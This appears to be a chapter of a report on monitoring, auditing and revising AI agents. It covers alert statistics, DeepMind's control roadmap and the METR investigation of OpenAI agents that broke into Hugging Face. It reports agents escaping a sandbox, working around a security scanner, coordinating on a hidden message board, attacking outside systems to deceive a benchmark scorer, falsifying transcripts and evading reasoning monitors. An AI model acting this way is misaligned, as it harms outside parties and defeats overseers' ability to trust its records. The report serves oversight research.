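OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures in tests of a model built to work on its own for very long periods. Checks on single actions had not prevented these failures, because each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on said to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its closed environment, then posted the results on GitHub. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and worked around a security scanner that had blocked its first attempt.

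OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to retain instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. The user knows the task but also has an interest in finishing it.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. It published no percentages, and the model did not always repeat its earlier misconduct in the replay, which makes the comparison less exact. One miss was a command that would have stopped every process the model was permitted to stop on that machine. It did no harm because it timed out. A company should decide whether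 to grade severity by the damage done or by what the agent attempted before reviewers start assigning levels, since this command would be minor by the first standard but might not be by the second.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the next several weeks. It had deliberately made the first version of the safeguards cautious and has since been trying to reduce needless interruptions. Its later *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats monitoring as one of three methods, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits, and describes the limits of each.

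### Google DeepMind's roadmap

Google DeepMind's June 2026 roadmap treats agents as possible insider threats that may use their access to work against the company. It breaks potential attacks into smaller steps that a monitor can look for. Models that the company trusts more than the working agent supervise its reasoning, plans and actions.

The safeguards become stricter as models become more capable. There are four detection levels, based on how well a model could avoid detection, and three response levels, based on how much harm it could do. According to The Decoder, the detection measures in the roadmap's diagram include monitoring reasoning, actions and internal activations, and the response measures include delayed alerts, access control and the ability to shut an agent down.

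Shah and Flynn name three measures of performance: coverage (the share of traffic monitored), recall (the share of misaligned behaviour caught) and time to response. Coverage and recall multiply. If a monitor reads 90% of traffic and catches 90% of the bad runs it reads, it catches 81% of all bad runs, assuming bad runs are equally common in the traffic it does not read. The true share is lower if agents misbehave more often in unusual, locally built setups and those setups have no monitor.

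A prototype has retrospectively analysed a million coding tasks. Most of the events it flagged came from agents misunderstanding the task or being too eager to complete it, not from hostile intent. DeepMind used the findings to help build a live monitor that checks Gemini Spark, another of its agents, for problems such as accidental data deletion. Shah and Flynn's announcement gives neither the number of flags nor the prototype's recall. Diario TI found no published outside review of the system, whereas METR has reviewed monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic.

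### Why most alerts can be false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts when misconduct is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 runs are bad. The monitor flags 90% of the bad runs (its **sensitivity**, or recall) and 1% of the sound ones (its **false-positive rate**).

| | Bad runs | Sound runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| No alert | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
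| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The probability that an alert is true is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of bad runs, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. Here it is 90 / 10,089, or about 0.9%. A reviewer would go through some 112 alerts to find one bad run. At ten minutes each, the alerts would take about 1,680 hours, or 42 working weeks for one person.

Raising the sensitivity to 100% would add ten true alerts and leave all 9,999 false ones. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alerts, and nearly half of all alerts would then be true. A second, more careful model can have a similar effect. If it dismisses 99% of the false alerts and keeps 90% of the true ones, people receive 81 true alerts and about 100 false ones, but the number of missed cases rises by nine to 19. The company has to measure the second model's accuracy on traces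 that the first has flagged, since these are likely to be harder to judge than ordinary ones.

OpenAI's March figures suggest a very low rate of moderate-level alerts. If "tens of millions" means 20 million, and each conversation counts as one trajectory, 1,000 alerts amount to one in 20,000 trajectories. Human reviewers can handle 1,000 alerts. But the alert rate doesn't measure the monitor's sensitivity, because a monitor that never raised an alert would have an even lower rate.

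### What a clean sample proves

To estimate what a monitor misses, people have to read traces that it did not flag. Suppose reviewers read 300 randomly chosen traces and find no fault. If the true fault rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

For samples of this size or larger, the upper bound is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of traces. Statisticians call this the **rule of three**. For 300 traces, the bound is about 1%, which still allows up to 10,000 faults in a million runs. If 100 runs in a million were bad, as in the example above, a sample of 300 would contain none of them about 97% of the time. To lower the bound to 100 in a million, reviewers would have to read 30,000 traces and find no faults.

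The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they recognise only half, the upper bound doubles to 2%. The sample must also be random. Employ
reports favour the incidents that are easiest to notice, so comparing the monitor with them cannot give a miss rate. Even if employees had reported 30 incidents chosen at random from all incidents, and the monitor had flagged all 30, it could still be missing up to about 10% of incidents.

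Sampling is also a poor way to find individual bad runs. In the example, a random 5% of the unflagged runs has a 40% chance of including any of the ten that the monitor missed. Diario TI reports that Anthropic samples part of its internal traffic at 0.2%, and that incidents from its cybersecurity evaluations were in that part. At this rate, a sample from a million runs with 100 bad ones would have about an 18% chance of including a bad run.

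### How well models judge traces

The 90% sensitivity in the example is an assumption. Published measurements vary widely, and most come from narrow tests. OpenAI's monitor of March 2026 scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but IT Brief UK notes that OpenAI considers this test easier than real deployments in several respects. In October, OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour from the July attack on Hugging Face with its current monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their closed environment. OpenAI ran this reconstruction itself and already knew about the incident. Diario TI reports that the monitors for such misconduct were not running during the original evaluation, so a more accurate monitor would not have helped.

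In an incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 model that METR examined, a monitor flagged about 1% of the agent's actions when it could read the agent's reasoning and about 50% when it could not. Diario TI suggests that a justification in the reasoning may have misled the monitor. This is one incident, but it contradicts the idea that a monitor always does better with more of the trace. A company could have one monitor judge the actions alone and another judge them together with the reasoning, then send the cases where they disagree to a person.

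The reasoning may also become less useful over time. OpenAI warned in 2025 that penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can teach it to hide its intent. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi quotes a later OpenAI finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. thezvi expects such monitoring to have little value soon where it matters most, but grants that monitors which see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

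These results, like those for the verifiers discussed earlier, vary too much for a single figure to describe how accurately models judge traces. A company therefore has to test its monitor on its own traces, using planted faults to estimate sensitivity and ordinary runs to estimate false alarms.

### The cost, and the people who read the alerts

Monitoring takes storage, computing and staff time. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose AI agents take on new clients. They argue that storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call becomes impractical, and that several companies hold the records and do not share them.

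Screening in two steps reduces the computing cost of monitoring. Anthropic's classifiers, which check a model's answers for policy violations, once added 23% to the cost of running the model. Running a light check on all traffic, and the expensive analysis only on what it flags, cut this to about 1%. These classifiers do not read agents' traces, so the saving for a trace monitor may differ, but its average cost per run is likewise c₁ + qc₂, where c₁ is the cost of the light check, c₂ the cost of the full check, and q the share of runs the light check flags. With invented values of c₁ = 0.5% and c₂ = 20% of the cost of a run, and q = 2%, monitoring adds 0.9% to the cost of a run. Also running the full check on a random 5% of the unflagged runs, to find what the light check missed, raises this to about 1.9%.

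Searching old records after an incident can cost far more. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI's review of its data for unauthorised access by its agents was costing over $500,000 a day.

Human review is harder to expand than computing power. Srikumar and Nguyen compare reviewing alerts with cybersecurity work, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of staff in security operations centres report burnout. Reviewers who have just dismissed a hundred false alerts may well dismiss a true one too quickly. If tired reviewers wrongly dismissed a tenth of the 90 true alerts in the example, the company would miss nine more cases, nearly as many as the monitor misses. Judging many of the alerts also requires knowledge of the agent's work. Someone trained only to sort alerts cannot tell whether a bank's agent made a defensible or a discriminatory decision about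 a client.

Alerts also have to reach somebody in time, because a monitor that responds within minutes gives little protection if its alert then waits over a weekend. Diario TI reports that METR found human review at Anthropic running days behind. At OpenAI, outside the training of its most advanced models, the system notifies staff only during working hours, and it does not notify them about internal coding traffic at all.

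Srikumar and Nguyen recommend focusing effort where an error would do the most harm, so an agent that checks loan applications gets closer monitoring than one that summarises meetings. The furniture buyer could have a person review every alert about a payment above 5,000 euros and a small random sample of the rest. Reviewing the sample takes time and reduces privacy. OpenAI limits how much of its employees' work other people read by showing reviewers only the interactions that look problematic, but somebody has to read some of the others to find out what the monitor misses.

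## Audits and incident investigations

A company that monitors its own agents decides which traces to read, who reads them and what to do about the findings. Its customers, suppliers and regulators have to trust its account of the results unless an outsider also reads the records.

### Three ways to read the same records

Monitoring, audits and incident investigations can all use the same traces. They differ in who reads the traces, when, and how much the reader depends on the company.

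| | Monitoring | Audit | Incident investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads | The company's software and staff | Someone who neither built nor runs the agent | A team formed for the purpose, from inside, outside or both |
| When | During a run or soon after | At fixed intervals, or before a decision such as a release | After harm or a near miss |
| Question | Does this run need attention now? | Do the controls work as the company claims? | What happened, and why? |
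| Independence | Low | High only if the auditor chooses the sample | Depends on who sets the scope and controls the report |

A monitor might flag the payment of invoice 208 within minutes. Once a year, an auditor might look up the approval for every payment above 5,000 euros on the bank statement. An investigator would start from invoice 208 and ask why the agent searched by the supplier's name, how many other payments relied on the wrong approval, and whether anyone at the company had noticed.

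### What an outside reader needs

An outside auditor needs the raw records, because a summary such as "approval found" would hide the fault in event 3. The auditor also needs the configuration history, because the company may be running version 2 of the workflow by the time of the audit, and version 2's rules will not explain what version 1 did.

Interviews with staff supply facts that nobody recorded. The finance manager may have approved invoice 208 by telephone, or someone in accounts may have known about the faulty search for weeks. The outside investigator must also be free to publish the findings. Otherwise the company learns the result, but a supplier who wants to know whether its invoices are safe does not.

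The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data for earlier cases, so that they can explain why a model misbehaved. Investigators could go further by removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. It had already documented 44 incidents at AI developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, so companies would have to choose which incidents to investigate this thoroughly.

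### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to break into a test program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string of text, the "flag", as proof. Hundreds of the agents broke into Hugging Face instead. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, describes the agents' conduct. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research.

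The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The original plan was two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice as gaps in the data emerged.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Evidence that most of the relevant activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A detailed reconstruction, and the discovery of falsified transcripts |

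They also had a copy of the message board the agents had used to communicate. It held about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. When reassembled, the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

The investigators used the board to test whether the transcripts were complete. Their method resembles Brömme's measure, which compares a log with an independent list of what it should contain. They drew 100 messages at random and had AI agents search the transcripts for the author of each. In the final set, the search found the exact action that wrote the message in 93 cases and a likely author in six more, leaving one message unexplained. With one failure in 100, the 95% upper bound on the share of messages without a known author is about 4.7%, which is consistent with the investigators' estimate that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.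 However, many transcripts had lost some material, so the records covered only a little over 90% of that activity.

The same test had shown that the earlier set was incomplete. OpenAI had chosen those 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, and when it repeated the test on a larger sample, it estimated that they contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. An investigator who relied on them alone would have missed most of the incident. The test also can't detect agents that never used this board. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had also communicated by other routes, though apparently much less.

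The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to check a clock. In a test on known times, the median error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours. A harness that recorded the time of every event would have made these estimates unnecessary.

### What the agents did, and why

OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation. A flaw that affects an estimated 30% to 40% of the benchmark's programs had made many of their tasks impossible to solve in the intended way. While looking for a way to cheat, some agents noticed that they shared a store of software packages with other agents and could leave messages in it. About 1,200 agents used it as a message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research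 model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had concluded from the benchmark's paper that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag improperly. They therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks.

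The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help the other agents. Agents could have several motives, but the main one was to understand the scorer for about 60% and to get solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. Even so, the finding corrects the first public accounts, such as The Decoder's in July, which described the goal as stealing test solutions.

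Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few asked whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent declined to take part. Another asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. A different agent vetoed the request as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed, although both were using a computer that agents had broken into. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

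The investigators do not know why a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They could not question the research model or test it under other conditions, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. They therefore could not find out whether the agents would have done worse things in a different situation.

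The agreed scope excluded other questions, including how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned remedies were adequate. OpenAI also set the investigation's dates, 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI says agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July. The investigation is therefore much better evidence of what the agents did in one week than of how well OpenAI managed them.

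### Falsified transcripts

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified tool calls, in which the recorded command differed from the one the agent had run. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. The agents were trying to fool the scorer and showed little sign of trying to deceive people. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in altering their transcripts in some way.

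A first search for deception missed all the falsified calls, and the investigators found them only on their third visit. The dedicated search that followed also missed some, including one by the agent that had founded the board, so the true share is probably higher than 7%. More skilful falsification might have left no visible trace. Wijk and colleagues think they are unlikely to have missed such falsification on a large scale, because they would then expect to see cases of intermediate skill too. This inference is reasonable, but it relies on searches that had already failed once.

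Agents also tried to alter records after the event. The investigators saw no successful edits or deletions of transcripts or board messages, but could not rule them out. OpenAI says agents had gained administrator rights on the system that held the board by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board. An anchored hash chain would have exposed later edits, but not the falsified tool calls, because those were false when first recorded.

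### Hugging Face's own records

When an agent may have falsified its transcript, the records of the system it attacked become more valuable. Hugging Face had its own logs, which OpenAI did not control. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face's forensic analysis found roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

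The two companies' records complement each other. Hugging Face could see what the agents did to its servers, but not that they were trying to cheat on a benchmark. OpenAI's transcripts contained the agents' reasoning, but Wijk and colleagues relied on timelines from both companies for some technical details of the break-in. The investigators could compare the sources where they overlapped. For example, Hugging Face reported shutting the agents out on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents finding that day that their stolen credentials no longer worked.

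The investigators made this comparison with a published account, without examining Hugging Face's logs themselves. For invoice 208, an auditor would do better to get the statement directly from the bank than to accept the company's copy.

### An OpenAI model as analyst

The three investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided for free. They searched the transcripts, classified what they found and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked samples by hand but say they had to defer substantially to the agents.

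The investigators give three reasons for caution. The first is error. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. The second is bias, since the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. When an attacking agent submitted malicious code under a harmless description, the analysing agent failed to say clearly that this was deceptive. The third is that the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, might have lied. It was one of the two models in the attack, where its copies had cooperated with other agents in work they knew was unwanted. The investigators noticed no lies but are not confident that they would have.

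The analysis was therefore independent of OpenAI's staff, but it relied on OpenAI's models. If the attacking and analysing agents shared a blind spot, it could have affected every search, including the one for deception. Repeating a sample of the classifications with another developer's model would have reduced this risk, though models from different developers also make some of the same mistakes. Wijk and colleagues say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI, which is hard to dispute given the volume of data.

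### Who controls the report

METR and Redwood were free to describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and the investigators paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the removals they mention.

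Critics objected that no other industry would call a report independent if its subject could edit it. This is a serious objection, because readers can't judge a removed passage and have to trust the investigators' assurance. But the published version includes much that embarrasses OpenAI, and the investigators describe the limits of their data and analysis at length.

The desire for future access puts a less visible pressure on investigators. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but its work depends on good relations with AI companies. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

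The terms of access varied widely across METR's later reviews of Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on far more, with about 11 weeks of access to data, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

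| Review | What the reviewers could use | The company's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident, August | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board, talks with nine researchers | Could redact non-public information |
| Anthropic on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could redact any part or veto publication |
| Anthropic on automated research, November | Internal data and staff interviews | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |

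Anthropic redacted nothing in the October review, which had the least evidence behind it, but redacted a lot in November. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. METR still published a disagreement. It thought Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low.

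OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company. Access like an employee's would solve many of the data problems that the Hugging Face investigators had, but it would not make a business partner impartial. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture, already a business partner, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

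### Duties to keep logs and duties to have them examined

All these reviews were voluntary. The law mostly covers an earlier step, record-keeping. The EU's AI Act sets record-keeping duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it.

| Article | Who must act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
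| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system in use, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs after its release |

The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices would probably not count as high-risk, so the furniture buyer may have no duty under these articles.

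None of the four articles requires an outsider to read the logs. Articles 26 and 72 do require the system's performance to be monitored, but by the deployer or the provider. A company could therefore comply fully without anyone else ever seeing its records.

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an international statement of research priorities with a companion report on managing agents, includes auditability among ten principles. An agent is auditable if authorised parties can reconstruct and verify its decisions and actions, during a run and afterwards. The guidance recommends that developers record inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. Deployers should protect the logs against tampering and use them to raise alerts. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software should keep the audit trail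 coherent.

Bengio and colleagues also describe a proposal by OpenAI to give users a ledger of the agent's actions, which they can check without approving every step. With such a ledger, the finance manager could have seen that approval 77 had been used for invoice 208, though only after the payment and if she had looked.

Regulators are reportedly converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct decisions. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic logging but does not expressly require tamper evidence. The principle that agents should be auditable by authorised parties also leaves open who those parties are. If a company authorises only its own staff, its agents may never be audited independently. The 2026 report on monitoring deployed systems by NIST, the US standards institute, does not require independent audits either, because NIST is not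 a regulator.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. At the federal level, leading laboratories signed a commitment to external auditors at the White House in September 2026, but Tom's Guide points out that it is voluntary. An audit requirement also needs rules about what auditors can access. An auditor given only OpenAI's first 285 transcripts could have delivered a report on time that covered less than a third of the relevant activity.

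## From a failed run to a proposed revision

After an alert or audit exposes a failed run, someone has to work out what to change. They collect similar failures, find the step where each run went wrong, and state a cause. They then propose the smallest edit that removes the cause, and the edit has to pass a test on past failures and successes.

### From the trace to a cause

Suppose the company checks 60 past payments above 5,000 euros, including invoice 208, and finds 14 without a valid approval. In nine of them, the agent relied on an approval for a different invoice. In the other five, it found the right approval but waited for the warehouse to confirm delivery, and the approval expired before the agent paid. A verifier returns the same result for all 14, but a better search for approvals would fix only the first nine.

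*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this sorting. Its software labels each failed run with what the verifier rejected, how the agent's behaviour contributed, and the general mechanism behind the failure. It groups two runs only if all three labels match. Grouping also protects against overreacting to a single failed run, which can mix a chance slip with a real fault in the harness (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026, *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*). Rules written for chance slips only clutter the instructions.

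The first visible error in the run for invoice 208 is the payment at event 4, but an earlier event may have caused it. The company can test this by restarting the run just after event 3 and replacing the search result with the correct one, which shows that no approval exists. If the agent then asks the finance manager for approval, the bad search result caused the payment. If it pays anyway, a better search will not prevent the error. The company needs to repeat the test several times because the model may respond differently each time.

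*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was misled by a symptom while fixing a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. The agent repaired the place where the error appeared without tracing the error back through the files that led to it. Software that checked the execution trace located the failure in a later step, where the agent had accepted the repair although tests were still failing. A revised instruction addressed both mistakes by telling the agent to follow the whole chain of errors and run the relevant tests, and the next attempt succeeded.

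Shah and Kathrotia describe two other ways to find the responsible step. One is to compare a failed run with a successful run of the same task. The other is to work backwards from the final error to the earliest step that wrote or misread the faulty value. For invoice 208, this would mean tracing the payment back to approval 77 and then to the search. They also advise leaving the harness alone if every tool worked and the model had all the information it needed but still failed on every attempt. In that case, the model probably lacks knowledge that editing the harness won't supply.

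It is unclear how accurately these methods find the right step, because developers mostly measure whether the resulting edits help, which is indirect evidence. Wang and colleagues took 20 questions about research papers that agents had answered wrongly and had a model revise the workflow. Averaged over five models, revisions solved about 22% of these cases when guided by a located step and 15% when not. Locating a step seems to help, but most of the failures remained, and the figures don't show whether the located step or the revision was wrong.

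### Choosing the edit

The company concludes that the nine bad payments happened because the workflow requires the agent to get an approval but includes no instructions for how to search for one. The company could address this in several places.

| What the company edits | Possible change | If the model ignores or misreads the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | "Search for approvals by invoice number" | The agent can still pay on approval 77 |
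| Tool description | A warning that a search by supplier may return approvals for other invoices | The agent can still pay on approval 77 |
| Workflow graph (the steps and their order) | A compulsory comparison of invoice numbers before payment | The comparison takes place, but a model that performs it may get it wrong |
| Blocking code | Refuse a payment unless invoice and amount match the approval | The harness refuses the payment |
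| Permissions | Limit the agent's bank login to 5,000 euros | The bank refuses the payment, even if the harness has a fault |

A written rule is weaker than an enforced one because it only makes the desired behaviour more likely. Some edits look enforced but still depend on the model following an instruction. In one *Self-Harness* experiment, the software added a limit of 50 tool calls. When the agent reached it, the code inserted a message telling the agent to stop repeating itself and choose a smaller step, but could not guarantee that the model would obey.

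The smallest edit is usually the best one to try first, since reviewers can see what it does and its side effects are easier to trace. Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks*, applied this principle to an agent that plays bargaining games. When a coding agent revised the workflow, they told it to change only the affected part and add the failed case to the tests. The coding agent still sometimes withdrew a change soon after making it. For example, it added one bargaining strategy at iteration 552 and had removed it by iteration 564.

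For the invoices, the company chooses the blocking code and tests it on all 60 payments. The code stops the nine payments that relied on the wrong approval and the five with expired approvals, although the suppliers in those five cases will still be paid late unless the agent learns to ask for a new approval. But the code also blocks two of the 46 payments that had been in order, which a test on the failed cases alone would have missed. Both times, the finance manager had approved an order once and the supplier had billed it in two instalments, so neither invoice matched the approved amount.

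### Checks before any run

Some faults can be found in a workflow before an agent runs it. Lean4Agent, published in June 2026, translates a workflow into Lean 4, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. It first checks the structure, for example whether every step is reachable and whether any step reads a value that no earlier step has produced. It then checks meaning by having a language model give each step preconditions, which must hold before the step starts, and postconditions, which should hold when it ends. Lean checks that the earlier steps establish every precondition.

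In version 1 of the invoice workflow, the approval step might have the postcondition "the agent has found an approval", and the payment step might have the precondition "an approval for this invoice and amount exists". Since the postcondition does not imply the precondition, the check would fail before the agent paid anyone. The check would pass if the company rewrote the approval step as "find the approval for this invoice", because Lean4Agent assumes the model can carry out each step correctly. An agent that still searched by supplier name would break that assumption, and only the trace of a run would show it.

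Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write the workflows for two kinds of task. For each kind, they picked three workflows that passed the check and three that failed, and ran them with five models.

| Tasks | Solved with passing workflows | Solved with failing workflows | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 difficult software repairs | 58.3% | 43.5% | 14.8 points (10.0 to 19.6) |
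| 100 questions about AI papers | 36.6% | 27.5% | 9.1 points (5.7 to 13.1) |

With only three workflows in each group, one unusually good or bad workflow could account for much of the difference. The passing workflows may also be better written in ways that the check does not measure. The conditions themselves were mostly sound. The researchers reviewed 1,460 of them by hand and found 36 errors, and correcting these did not change any verdict.

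### Accepting an edit only without measured regression

Self-Harness, also from June 2026, lets a model revise the harness it runs in. The developers divide the tasks into two sets. The model sees traces only from the held-in set, and it proposes several small edits, each aimed at one group of failures. The software then runs every edited harness on both sets. If Δ_in and Δ_out are the changes in the number of successful attempts on the held-in and held-out sets, it accepts an edit only if

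Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_out ≥ 0 and max(Δ_in, Δ_out) > 0

An edit must improve the result on at least one set without lowering it on the other. The model's weights and the evaluator stay fixed.

The experiments used three models and drew 64, 100 and 180 tasks from three benchmarks, with two attempts per task. The only baseline was the initial harness, which the developers had deliberately kept minimal. The table gives success rates on the held-out tasks before and after the revisions.

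| Benchmark (held-out tasks) | MiniMax M2.5 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, command-line work (21) | 40.5% → 61.9% | 23.8% → 38.1% | 42.9% → 57.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair (33) | 34.8% → 40.9% | 18.2% → 39.4% | 48.5% → 50.0% |
| AppWorld, work across several apps (90) | 45.6% → 55.0% | 20.0% → 44.4% | 41.1% → 77.8% |

One AppWorld task resembles the invoice case. The agent had to request money from people who had not yet paid their share. With the original harness, it asked all seven participants. The revised harness made the agent read every page of the transaction list. The agent then found that four had already paid and asked only the other three.

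Some of the gains are large, but the smallest, GLM-5's on software repair, amounts to one more successful attempt out of 66. The software also used the held-out tasks to decide which edits to keep, so it favoured edits that did well on them, partly by luck. There was no third set of tasks to provide an independent test. If several edits pass separately, the published algorithm merges them and makes the result the new version without first testing the combination, although two useful edits can conflict.

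In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) apply a similar test while the agent is working. Their software scores the agent's progress after each turn and looks for a stall or a sharp drop. If a further check confirms a problem, the agent reads a notice about it and writes a rule to prevent it. A program outside the agent's control then replays up to three sessions that failed and up to two "protected" sessions that went well. The rule must raise the score that prompted it by at least 0.05, on a 0-to-1 scale, in at least one failed session. No score in any replayed session may fall by 0.05 or more.

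Of the 383 rules rejected after replay, 211 had fixed the failure that prompted them but broken something that had worked. Another 420 rules passed, so about a third of the rules that fixed their own failure broke something else. The true share may be higher, because testing a rule on only two protected sessions can miss side effects. If the company tested its new code on two of its 46 sound payments, chosen at random, it would have only about a 9% chance of including either of the instalments that the code wrongly blocks.

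The researchers could not replay sessions on Terminal-Bench, so they checked whether the failure recurred in the next three sessions. This weaker test involves no protected sessions, and it rejected none of the proposed rules.

Agents with the Self-Healing Harness had higher average task scores than unmodified agents in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically clear. Tayebati and colleagues did not test an agent that keeps every rule it writes, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from the gate. The system cost 1.72 times as much to run as the unmodified agent, and tasks took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long.

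### Keeping experience out of the approved workflow

An agent often learns something useful during a run, such as where a website has moved a button. *SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) lets the agent use such a discovery at once, but the agent cannot change the approved workflow directly. It keeps its discoveries in a temporary memory. After the run, separate maintenance agents can turn them into a proposed new version, which enters the repository of approved workflows only after passing tests.

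SKILL.nb stores each workflow as a notebook, a document that mixes text with runnable code. Each step has a purpose, a written procedure, checks that must hold before and after it, and sometimes code. If the code fails a check, the agent falls back on the written procedure, and if that fails too, on the purpose alone. Steps that succeed repeatedly can become code, and code that needs frequent repair can go back to text.

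El Hattami and colleagues tested SKILL.nb on 812 website tasks against three other methods, which they ran themselves. It solved 53.7% of the tasks, compared with 49.8% for ReasoningBank, the best alternative, which stores lessons from earlier runs as text for the model to read. The gap was wider on repeated use. After three more runs with changed wording and starting pages, SKILL.nb still succeeded on 91.7% of the tasks it had initially solved, compared with 76.2% for ReasoningBank. SKILL.nb's repairs recovered 72.9% of later failures with a regression rate of 4.2%, compared with 63.0% and 15.0% for ReasoningBank.

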